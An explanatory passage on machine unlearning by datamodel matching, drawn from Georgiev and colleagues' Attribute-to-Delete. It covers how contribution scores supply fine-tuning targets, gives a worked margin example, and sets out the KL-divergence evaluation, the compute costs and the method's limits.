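If contribution scores can predict a retrained model's outputs, they can also be used to unlearn. Gradient ascent has no set stopping point, and the right one differs between deleted examples. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem, and they use the outputs predicted from contribution scores as the targets.

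Let f(x) be the trained model's output on x, and β_i(x) the contribution of training example i to that output. The predicted output after retraining without S is

h(x) = f(x) − Σ β_i(x), summed over the examples i in S.

Their algorithm, datamodel matching, has three steps:

1. Take the whole forget set and a small random sample of the retain set.
2. Calculate the target h(x) for each of these examples.
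3. Fine-tune the trained model to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.

For a classifier, the output can be the margin, which is how far the correct class leads the others. Suppose a deleted photograph of a truck has a margin of 5. It contributed 3 to its own margin, and another deleted photograph of the same truck contributed 1, so the target is 5 − 3 − 1 = 1. A retained photograph of a similar truck might have a margin of 4 and a target of 3, because the deleted photographs contributed 1 to its margin. Ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set would tend to keep that margin at 4.

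To judge the result, Georgiev and colleagues train 100 models without the forget set and unlearn it from 100 others. For each photograph, they compare the two distributions of margins using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and their averages differ by 2, the divergence is 2²/2 = 2. A model that guesses at random would pass many membership inference tests, since it treats deleted and unseen photographs alike, but it would fail this test.

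The first test, called oracle matching, ran the fine-tuning step with true targets from retrained models. On two image datasets, it came close to the results of retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Training from scratch took more than 60% of a full run to match the retrained models as well on the forget set. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as true ones. Several older methods were worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. The largest remaining errors were on a small share of the retained photographs.

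The 5% figure excludes the computation needed to estimate the scores. Georgiev and colleagues estimated them by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random subsets, which is possible only for small networks. The scores can be reused for later deletion requests. Estimating them with TRAK took a thousandth of the computation and gave worse but still useful results.

This also tests the scores themselves, and is a more relevant test than the LDS for someone who wants to value a particular source. The forget sets included groups of related photographs as well as random ones. Knowing how much each photograph contributed to its own margin was enough for random groups, but worked much less well for related groups, because related photographs also contribute to one another's margins. Training more models kept raising the LDS, but the unlearning results levelled off. Georgiev and colleagues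 suggest that this is because the LDS tests large random subsets, while deletion removes small, deliberately chosen ones.

A model unlearned in this way is not useful for measuring what S contributed. Its outputs differ from the original model's by roughly the contributions used to compute the targets, so comparing the two would only reproduce the scores.

If an example's contributions are all close to zero, removing it barely changes any target. Researchers reported in 2025 that unlearning can skip such low-influence examples, which saves computation when the forget set is large. Duplicates make this risky, because a developer who skips both copies of an article fails to remove what the model learned from them.
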